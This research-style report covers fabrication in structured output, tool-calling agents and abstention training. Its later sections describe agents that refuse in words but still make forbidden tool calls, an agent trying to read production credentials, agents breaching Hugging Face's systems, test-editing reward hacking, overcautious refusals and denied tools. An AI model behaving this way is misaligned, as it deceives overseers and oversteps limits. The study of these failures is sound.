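### Schemas and constrained decoding

The form is often a JSON schema, like this one for summarizing customer support calls:

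```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["angry", "frustrated", "neutral", "satisfied"]
    },
    "main_complaints": {
      "type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1
    },
    "representative_quote": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment", "main_complaints", "representative_quote"],
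  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" keyword restricts the sentiment to one of four words. The model must name at least one complaint and include every field listed under "required". The quote can be any string.

An operator can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or have the serving software enforce it through constrained decoding. OpenAI describes how this works. The software converts the schema into a grammar, works out after every token which tokens may come next, and sets the probability of all others to 0. The allowed tokens then share the whole probability:

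P′(token i) = P(token i) / Σ_{j allowed} P(token j)

Suppose a call has no transcript. When the model reaches the sentiment field, it gives 0.90 to tokens that would begin a remark about missing data, 0.06 to "frustrated", 0.03 to "neutral" and 0.01 to "angry" (the numbers are invented and treat each word as one token). Constrained decoding blocks the remark and rescales the remaining probabilities, so "frustrated" rises from 0.06 to 0.60. The operator's program receives a valid value with a fairly high probability and no record of the 0.90 given to the remark.

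### The same question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models to describe how people had reacted to 40 invented social media posts. Each post came with the number of likes and replies but no reply text. Any concrete description counted as a fabrication. The models answered in a few sentences of free text, in a schema that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null in every field, or in a schema that required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a quote. The prompt contained the schema, but no software enforced it.

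The table shows how often each model fabricated, in percent of 40 trials (53 for Opus 4.8 with the two schemas).

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Schema without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
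| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 almost always indicated that it had no reply data when the format allowed it, and never did so when the format left no way to. The nine open-weight models (the first nine rows), which anyone can download, mostly fabricated the data in every format, averaging 91% in free text and 94% with escape values. Of these nine, only Gemma 4 26B used the escape values often.

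Without escape values in the schema, the three Claude models behaved differently. Haiku ignored the schema in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the form. Sonnet filled it in. Opus wrote prose in 39 of 53 trials, fabricated in about 7 and gave an honest answer in JSON in the rest. Adding escape values to Haiku's schema raised fabrication from 0% to 58%, so operators who add them to prevent fabrication can make it worse. Apparently, giving Haiku an honest way to complete the form also made it more willing to fill the form with fabricated answers.

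Usman concludes that resistance to fabricating comes from training, not size. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how the models were trained.

A second test used 20 support tickets whose calls had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again fabricated only when the schema had no escape values, and then it did so every time. The Claude models never fabricated in any format. Sonnet, which had described imaginary crowds in at least 90% of trials, declined to describe a customer for all 20 tickets. So an operator can't assume that a model that passes with one form will pass with another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, which shows they weren't just avoiding the form.

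Usman also ran five of the open models under constrained decoding. When the grammar permitted escape values, the models fabricated in every trial. In 40 trials each, none used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two models used one a total of 12 times in a field for how controversial the post was, so at least those two could produce one. Usman interprets this as the models preferring to use escape values only where they don't have to give up an answer. But the same five models had fabricated in 82% to 100% of their free-text trials, so they may not have recognized that the information was missing.

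### Closed lists and free strings

On the tickets without transcripts, GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 trials, complaints in 3, and a quote in none. In the quote field it wrote "no quote available". A string field can hold a disclaimer like this, but a field limited to a fixed list of values can't unless the list includes one. These counts contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the model quotes customers it never heard.

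The type of field may not be the whole explanation. As Usman acknowledges, inventing a customer's words is a more obvious fabrication than choosing a mood. The tickets also gave some grounds for guessing the mood. GPT-5.5, for example, inferred that the customer was frustrated from clues such as the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. A support manager might make the same guess, but the database would record it as though somebody had heard the call.

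If a model puts a disclaimer such as "no quote available" in a string, a person reading it will understand, but a program that prints customer quotes on a dashboard would print the disclaimer as a customer quote.

### Instructions that the schema defeats

Prompt instructions against fabrication can fail when the schema has no escape values. In an earlier version of Usman's task, forbidding the models to infer sentiment cut fabrication in free text from 39% to 4%. In the schema without escape values, the same instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three of the four open models tested. The fourth, Phi-4, went from 100% fabrication to 0% by filling every field with null. Opus avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials.

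Other evidence confirms that such instructions work well in free text. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only part of a question. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced unsupported claims about the uncovered parts from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model did not follow Usman's instruction when the schema required a value. The tasks differ, but an operator who has tested an instruction in chat should test it again after switching to JSON.

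### Honest answers that break the parser

Haiku and Opus mostly avoided fabricating by writing prose where the operator's program expected JSON. An honest explanation and a malfunction both produce a parsing error, so the program can't distinguish between them.

Such errors are common enough that a few declines could go unnoticed among them. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and checked the output with software. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed the check. In 681 of these, the model had put its JSON inside a Markdown code block, and only 48% of those passed once the software removed the markers. Verma's detailed classification of failures has no category for declining, so a reply in prose with no JSON would count as a general parsing error.

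When a model's output fails a check, many programs send the error message back to the model and ask again, up to three more times in Verma's setup. Retrying makes sense when the error is a misplaced comma, but when the model declined because it lacked the information, the program is asking again for something the model doesn't have. Neither study measured how often a model then makes up an answer.

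Suppose 500 of an operator's tickets lack a transcript. At the rates in Usman's ticket test, GPT-5.5 would add 500 invented moods to the database. Haiku would cause 500 parsing errors and, if it kept declining, 1,500 useless retries. With escape values, GPT-5.5 would mark all 500 tickets as lacking evidence.

For the tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON with fields of its own, a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal, although in this report's terms the model abstained. A strict program still rejects the object because it doesn't match the schema, but the reason is easy to find in the log. Usman suggests training models to respond this way. Operators can already get a similar result with a schema that allows either a completed record or a decline with a reason. OpenAI doesn't accept such a choice at the top level of a schema, so it has to go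 inside a field.

Under fully enforced constrained decoding, the grammar would block both Haiku's prose and Opus's own object. Usman did not test the Claude models that way. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, but the guide lists no such exception for missing information. Haiku's rate of 0% might therefore rise if an operator turned enforcement on.

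### Does the format cause the fabrication?

Usman claims that the form itself causes hallucination. The strongest support comes from GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate rose from 0% to 100% when the escape values were removed from the schema and the posts and scoring code stayed the same. With 40 trials per schema, the 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 9% and 91% to 100%, so chance is not a credible explanation.

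The comparison with free text is less controlled, because a language model judge scored the prose while code scored the JSON, and because the schema asked for themes and a quote that a short paragraph could leave out. For most of the open models, the format could change little. For Haiku, the schema without escape values had the opposite effect. The results support the narrower claim that a form with no way to decline makes some otherwise honest models fabricate.

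The study has one author, two kinds of input and 10 to 53 trials per result. Ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. Usman generated the posts and tickets from templates, so they probably vary less than real ones. The GPT and Claude models ran inside their makers' coding tools, which may add their own instructions. Usman argues that these instructions could only have weakened the effect, but they could just as well have strengthened it by making the models stick more closely to the requested format.

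No replication of the study appears to exist. The nearest independent test is *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026), which had small Qwen3 models choose one of ten tools or answer "None". One tool was suitable in 200 cases, and none was suitable in another 200. Lee compared free generation with constrained decoding that permitted only the ten names and "None". Because constrained decoding also shortens the answer, a third condition only stopped the model at the end of its first line. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in English (some figures are derived from the differences Lee reports).

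| Model | No suitable tool: free | No suitable tool: first line only | No suitable tool: constrained | Suitable tool: free | Suitable tool: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |

With constrained decoding, the models chose the right tool more often but abstained correctly less often, even though "None" was still an option. In Korean, correct abstention fell clearly in only one of the three models. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar drop, from 83.6% to 60.9%, with Qwen2.5-3B constrained to a list that included "None".

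Lee also measured the share of probability that the grammar blocked at the first token. In an exploratory analysis, this share was unrelated to the damage below about 0.48 but strongly related to it above that. An operator who runs an open model could log the share as a warning that the model was about to write something else.

These losses seem large next to those in *The Format Tax* (2026), which measured accuracy on answerable questions. Asking for a format lowered average accuracy from 61.5% to 57.3%, and enforcing the format lowered it only slightly further, to 55.7%. Lee points out that an ordinary schema restricts how a model writes its answer, whereas a closed list restricts which answers it can give.

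As in Usman's results, models differed in *SilentProbe* (2026), which offered them a tool with about twenty parameters, including some whose values they could not know. Two models filled in an unguessable parameter in every call, and five others never did. Models also invent records in real products, though rarely. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 responses from a travel agent program and found five in which the model made up flights that fit the schema. In all five, the model had never received the flight table it needed.

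### What vendors advise

OpenAI warns in its documentation that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, a model must provide a value for a required field, and relies mainly on its training data if the prompt lacks the information. Google Cloud recommends nullable fields, which accept null, and says they help reduce hallucinations, but gives no measurements. In its example, a weather report doesn't mention Tuesday's wind, so the model returns null for that value.

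OpenAI's example of a nullable temperature unit allows the types "string" and "null" but lists only "F" and "C" as values. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must match both an allowed type and a listed value, so null would be invalid. An operator who copies this example can fix it by adding null to the list.

Some technical limits restrict the use of escape values. Anthropic allows at most 16 parameters with more than one type in a request, because a grammar with many such parameters takes a lot of computation to compile. A form with 20 nullable fields would therefore fail. Adding "insufficient_evidence" to a closed list of strings doesn't count towards this limit. Anthropic also warns that the model may change the capitalization of a listed value, so the operator's program should recognize "Insufficient_evidence" too.

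### Escape values in practice

Models in some working systems use escape values much more reliably than the open models did in Usman's test. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) extracted 53 facts from each of 24,588 summaries of cancer cases. The model could report that a summary did not mention a fact, and the software rejected values without a supporting passage from the text. In a sample of 5,300 entries, 4,218 were empty in the reference answers, and the system filled in only 34 of those (0.8%). In about a fifth of the summaries, at least one entry failed the check, most often because the quoted passage was not in the summary.

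A model can also return an escape value when it should have found the information. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026), 96.8% of the fields that the system left empty were correctly empty, but for date fields the figure was only 69.8%. Dates accounted for about two thirds of all the wrongly empty fields. Operators should therefore check each type of field separately.

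"No" and "not mentioned" are easy to confuse. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026), models read hospital discharge notes and answered 17 questions with "yes", "no" or "not_documented". Their answers often differed across three wordings of the prompt. Most of these differences disappeared when Murin merged "no" and "not_documented", so the models were largely consistent about what was present but not about whether a note ruled something out or didn't mention it. A single value for both is more dependable if the distinction doesn't affect what the operator does next.

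### Repairing a schema

Every field in the call summary schema needs to change. The third column shows what GPT-5.5 would likely return for a call without a transcript, based on its behavior in Usman's test, and the last column shows the output the operator wants.

| Field | Original rule | Likely output | Repaired rule | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer_sentiment | One of four moods | "frustrated" | One of four moods or "insufficient_evidence" | "insufficient_evidence" |
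| main_complaints | At least one entry | ["Not available"] | A list, which may be empty, or null | null |
| representative_quote | Any string | "No quote available" | Any string or null | null |

All three fields stay required, so the model can't omit one. An empty list now means the customer had no complaints, and null means it's unknown whether they had any. The sentiment field's description should also limit the model to the customer's words, because otherwise it may still infer a mood from the ticket's priority.

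Software can then check what the model returns. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) is a writing tutor that attaches its questions to passages of a student's essay. The model can return null instead of a passage, and the server discards any passage that does not appear word for word in the essay. The same check would catch an invented customer quote. *BatteryLake* (2026), which collects data on batteries, requires every value to have an exact quotation that supports it, the quotation's source and a confidence score. A text search can confirm that the quotation exists, but not that it supports the value.

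The operator should test the repaired form on calls with and without transcripts. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from business documents, has a suitable scoring rule that gives a correct null the same credit as a correct value and counts both invented values and needless nulls as errors. If a small model never uses the new options, as in Usman's test of constrained decoding, the operator needs another model or a check outside the model. Such a check is simple for these tickets because the program can detect a missing transcript and fill in the escape values without calling the model.

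## Does declining in words stop an agent from acting?

An agent is a language model that calls tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. The operator's software normally runs each call regardless of the text around it. If a response contains both "I can't help with that" and a call that sends an email, the software will normally still send the email.

An agent can decline an action by making no tool call or by calling a tool meant for declining, such as report_no_answer. Software can easily detect that the agent made no call, but not whether it refused, lacked a suitable tool, asked a question or answered from memory. A call to a tool for declining records the decision and can include a reason.

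### When no tool fits

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool use, has an "irrelevance" category in which none of the available functions suits the request. A model passes if it makes no call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 62.5% for open models and 80.2% for top models, which means that even the leading models of early 2026 made a pointless call about one time in five.

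*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that BFCL's irrelevance test checks only whether a model makes a call, not what it does instead. In the *When2Call* benchmark, a model chooses between a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that it can't answer. Every question requires a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. Eight open models from 2024 made the right choice on 43% to 51% of the questions. When no tool was available, Llama 3.1 8B preferred a tool call 67% of the time. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses raised another 8-billion-parameter model's score from 49% to 70%. Its score on the BFCL test rose from 36% to 78%, and it remained as accurate on requests that needed a call.

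A model can also pass the irrelevance test because the scoring software can't parse its calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found that Phi-4-mini scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% on every category that requires a call. It mostly wrote prose, often with the call written as Python code, and BFCL counts any response without a parseable call as a correct decline. With a more lenient parser, its irrelevance score fell to 87.5%, while its accuracy on one group of requests that needed a call rose from 0% to 24.7%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that wrote calls in its own format appeared to decline correctly 97.5% of the time.

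The irrelevance score is still useful if the software can read the calls. In the same evaluation, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were about equally accurate when a call was needed (54.5% and 55.5%). When no call was appropriate, Llama made none in 79% of cases and Mistral in 46%.

Training can make a model less likely to call any tool, which also raises its irrelevance score. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mix that included public examples of tool use, some of which contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools". On 400 simple requests, the original model always made a call, but the tuned model made none on 374. In 255 of those responses, it denied having the tool it had been given. The table shows how different training data affected the model.

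| Training data | Irrelevance score | Accuracy when a call is needed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 88.0% | 7 |
| Public examples with refusal phrases | 95.8% | 31.4% | 37 |
| Refusal phrases filtered out | 75.0% | 84.8% | 24 |
| Filtered, plus tools that nearly fit | 89.6% | 86.7% | 64 |

The training data for the last version included 1,500 examples of the model declining to use a tool that was on the right topic but couldn't do what the user wanted. This restored the irrelevance score but didn't make the model more careful with suitable tools. Of all the versions, this one most often spent or refunded money without asking.

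Many irrelevance tests are also too easy because they pair each request with a random tool. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose tools that had the wrong purpose but had fields the request could fill. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters called random tools at most 0.16% of the time, but they called the tools with fillable fields 11% to 42% of the time. When the tools had more of these fields, the rate reached 90% in the worst case.

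Replacing one of a tool's fields with one that the request didn't mention reduced wrong calls by 58% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Watt-Tool-8B. Liu and colleagues also found two competing processes in the models, one that checks the tool's purpose and one that matches details in the request to the tool's fields. Strengthening the first relative to the second removed about 80% of the errors. An operator who tests an agent should therefore include tools that nearly fit the request.

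### When an unnecessary tool suppresses the answer

A model that correctly leaves a tool alone may still fail to answer the question. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked each question once without tools and once with a related but unnecessary tool, such as one that looks up astronomical data. With the tool available, average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

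| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with an unnecessary tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite would score 92% on a test that only checks for calls, yet it answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied to the same question that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Llama's errors look different, because it called the unnecessary tool for most questions.

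A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's share of correct answers from 23.4% to 64.4%. Across the models, the instruction recovered most of the lost answers, but the models then used the tool somewhat less when they needed it. An example of successful tool use earlier in the conversation was less dependable, restoring 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but making 232 others wrong.

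Zeng and colleagues saw a smaller drop on grade-school math problems that models could usually solve without tools. With tools available, the average accuracy of six frontier models fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. Some of this drop may be a statistical artifact, because the researchers selected problems on which each model had already done well.

### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law in matched versions, including one for chat and one for an agent with tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that asked for protected health data or left out a required approval. The table shows the results under ordinary prompting; the last column is calculated from the paper's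 other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often for requests it had refused in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen3-14B. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but the share of refused requests that Qwen still carried out was more than twice Llama's. Command R made unsafe calls least often, mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

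Safety instructions in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, they reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

Only the agent versions named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) instead kept each harmful request unchanged and varied the instructions and tools around it, testing eight open models. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were available. When the models could see the tools, refusals fell in all eight, even with instructions to reply in prose, and they fell further with instructions to act.

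In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the refusal rate was 94% in chat, 55% with visible tools and 10% with an instruction to act. In Gemma-4-12B, the rates were 94%, 87% and 78%. The two models would look equally safe in a chat test. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because a language model judged the chat responses, while software checked the others for tool calls.

### Refusing and calling in the same conversation

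These experiments compare what a model does in separate conversations. An agent can also refuse and act in the same conversation, as Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, harmful requests, most of which included attempts to get around safety training. They counted the conversations in which an agent made a forbidden tool call but refused the request and revealed no personal data in its final message.

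With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 conversations with a verbal refusal but had made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The share of refusals with a forbidden call was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other models. With safety instructions in the prompt, this share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 219 conversations across the six models still contained both a verbal refusal and a forbidden call.

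Some of these refusals are consistent with the agent's actions. An agent might look up a record, see that it is private and then refuse to pass it on. Of the 219 conversations, 167 contained exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but a model that recognized the problem only after seeing the data would also make one call and then refuse. However, a refusal after the call comes too late to prevent a payment or a deletion.

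In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models harmful requests together with a web address, and a tool to fetch the page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their calls to the tool. The study counted only refusals in the same turn as the call, so the tool's result can't have prompted them. Mistral-Nemo-12B refused in 46.6% of its calls, and its final answer was harmful after 86.8% of them, so in at least a third of its calls it refused, fetched the page anyway and then gave a harmful answer.

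An agent that makes no tool call can still write something harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but 64.5% of its responses without a call were harmful. An operator therefore has to check both the calls and the text.

An agent may also appear careful because it seldom uses tools. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's conversations, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it called no tool in 74% of them. Among conversations with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time.

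In one case, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it but decided to use the tools anyway, because they "have their own access controls". It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, but the researchers' software blocked the attempts. Blocking calls this way did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. Blocking reduced the share of conversations in which personal data reached the user, by 6 to 31 points. An operator who wants to prevent an action should block the call in software, regardless of what the model writes.

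### Why refusals weaken when tools are present

Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that models no longer recognize a request as harmful when they have tools. They computed a direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, and it also separated them when the models had tools. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

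In chat, most models refused even the requests that looked least harmful by this measure. With tools, a request generally had to look more harmful before they refused it.

Gupta and colleagues measured a similar internal signal associated with refusing. It was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 13% to 34% in the other models. Usually the model stopped calling tools altogether, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal thus affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Steering the models strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also blocked many harmless ones or garbled the text.

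Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the gap comes from safety training, which is mostly based on rating text and may not fully carry over to tool calls. An experiment by Nawal and colleagues supports the idea that it partly carries over. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly, so their results provide little evidence about refusals. The researchers trained each model only once.

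These studies of internal causes cover open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, mostly without extended reasoning. None identifies when in training the gap arises.

### Tools for reporting a problem or ending a conversation

An agent that has a tool for declining can decline by calling it. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), BFCL's developers added such a tool, flag_task_unachievable, to the multi-turn test on October 31, 2024, and removed it on November 8. They also stopped checking whether a model holds back when information is missing. The test now scores what the model does once it has the information, so a model gets no credit for asking.

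Without such a tool, an agent with an impossible task may keep trying or cheat. In an internal OpenAI security test, agents given impossible tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns (Gomez, 2026, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*).

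Gomez gave eight frontier models nine programming problems whose automatic tests had faults, such as rejecting valid solutions. An agent could cheat by writing the expected outputs directly into its program or by editing the tests. Some agents had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, and some had a written policy against cheating. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

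| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Escalation tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy document, six of the eight models never cheated, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved did not change noticeably. A brief system prompt instruction not to cheat, used alone, lowered the cheating rate only to 16.9%.

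The reports also helped find defects. Of 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect. In the runs with the tool, monitoring the agents' visible reasoning and code comments revealed the defect 38.2% of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. An operator can read a report without searching the rest of the log.

However, every task in this comparison was faulty, and even agents with both the tool and the policy reported a problem in only about a quarter of runs. Gomez did not offer the tool on sound tasks, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The prompt also described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", which may account for some of the improvement.

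In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps, for extreme cases of persistent harm or abuse. Claude should use it only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic told Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

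After a written refusal, a user can keep repeating the request in the same conversation. Once Claude ends the conversation, the user can't send any more messages in it, but can start a new conversation or edit an earlier message to create a new branch. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to encounter this feature, but did not say in its announcement how often Claude used it.

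## Can training lead a model to misuse the option to abstain?

A model that can abstain still has to learn when to do so. Many developers teach this with reinforcement learning, which makes the model's high-scoring responses more likely. A badly chosen scoring rule can teach the model never to abstain because guessing scores higher, or to abstain on everything because that avoids the penalty for wrong answers. It can also teach the model to write long, non-committal replies that score well without answering the question.

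### Scores that favor guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare language models to students facing a hard exam. If a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank, a student should always guess. They argue that most tests of language models work this way, so developers who optimize for those tests get models that guess. They propose changing how the leading tests score abstention, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place. In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they make the same case against tests that measure only accuracy.

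Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four widely used tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. If each error subtracted 1 point, the same guess would lose half a point on average. Ravikumar also cites a 2025 index that subtracts a point for each error. Only three of its 36 models scored above 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

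The incentive is stronger when developers train on such a score. *KARL* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its abstention rate on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, fell from 32.5% to zero. After training, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, up from 23%, but it answered 63% incorrectly, up from 44.5%.

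The habit can also spread to other tasks. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which training on math problems without tools made models more likely to call unavailable tools.

### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a penalty λ of 1. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model writes several responses to each question and learns from how they compare. Each response gets an advantage, which is positive if the training should make the response more likely and negative if it should make it less likely:

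advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer and both earn −1, both advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing about which is better. With the three-way reward, the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If the group instead contains one abstention and one correct answer, the abstention gets the negative advantage. The same reward can encourage abstaining on questions the model gets wrong and discourage it on questions the model gets right. *TruthRL* reports that, during training, abstention rose in groups without a correct answer and fell in groups with one.

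### How a model can come to abstain on everything

Che and colleagues show that a reward of this kind can also silence a model on questions it would answer correctly. They study a model that makes an explicit decision before each response, much like one that starts with a [refuse] or [respond] token. The model computes a number v for the question and answers with probability

P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

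If an answer would be correct with probability q, answering is worth m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average, as in Chow's rule. Abstaining is worth 0, so the expected reward is P(answer) × m. Developers usually also add an anchor, which is a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those of the original model. It should keep training from changing the model too much. Reward and anchor together push v by

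P(answer) × (1 − P(answer)) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where β is the strength of the anchor and v₀ is the original model's value of v. The term β(v − v₀) pulls v back towards v₀. However, the factor in front multiplies both the reward's push and the anchor's pull, and it approaches 0 when the model almost never answers.

Suppose that λ is 4, β is 0.01, and the original model answers a question with probability 0.9. The answer would be correct 95% of the time, so m is 0.75 and the model should answer. If P(answer) has dropped to 0.5, the push back towards answering is about 0.19. If P(answer) has dropped to 0.001, the push is about 0.0008, or about 230 times weaker, because the model now answers only once in a thousand attempts and so almost never receives the reward for answering. The anchor doesn't help much, because its pull is also about 60 times weaker.

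P(answer) can first drop on an easy question because of the other questions in the training data. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have a 25% chance of a correct answer and the other 20 have a 95% chance. At λ = 4, answering a hard question loses 2.75 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.75, so a model that answers everything loses about 2.05 points per question. If the model could set v separately for each question, training would lower it for the hard ones and raise it for the easy ones, and the result would come close to Chow's rule. In practice, the model computes v from features that all questions share. Lowering v for the 80 hard questions therefore also lowers it for the 20 easy ones, and P(answer) can approach 0 on all 100 before the model learns to distinguish the easy questions from the hard ones.

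A developer who watches only the average reward could easily miss this. In the example, the reward rises from −2.05 to 0 as the model stops answering questions, and a model that followed Chow's rule perfectly would average only 0.15. Most of the possible improvement comes from no longer answering the hard questions, so the reward curve looks like one from successful training.

A stronger anchor is not an easy fix. The usual anchor is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which is limited even for a model that never answers. In the example, the divergence comes to about 2.3, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023 points per question, far less than the 2.05 points the model saves by not answering. Che and colleagues show that the effect of another common safeguard, rewarding randomness in the model's choices, fades in the same way. Computing the KL divergence in the opposite direction would keep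 the model answering at least occasionally, but developers don't normally do this.

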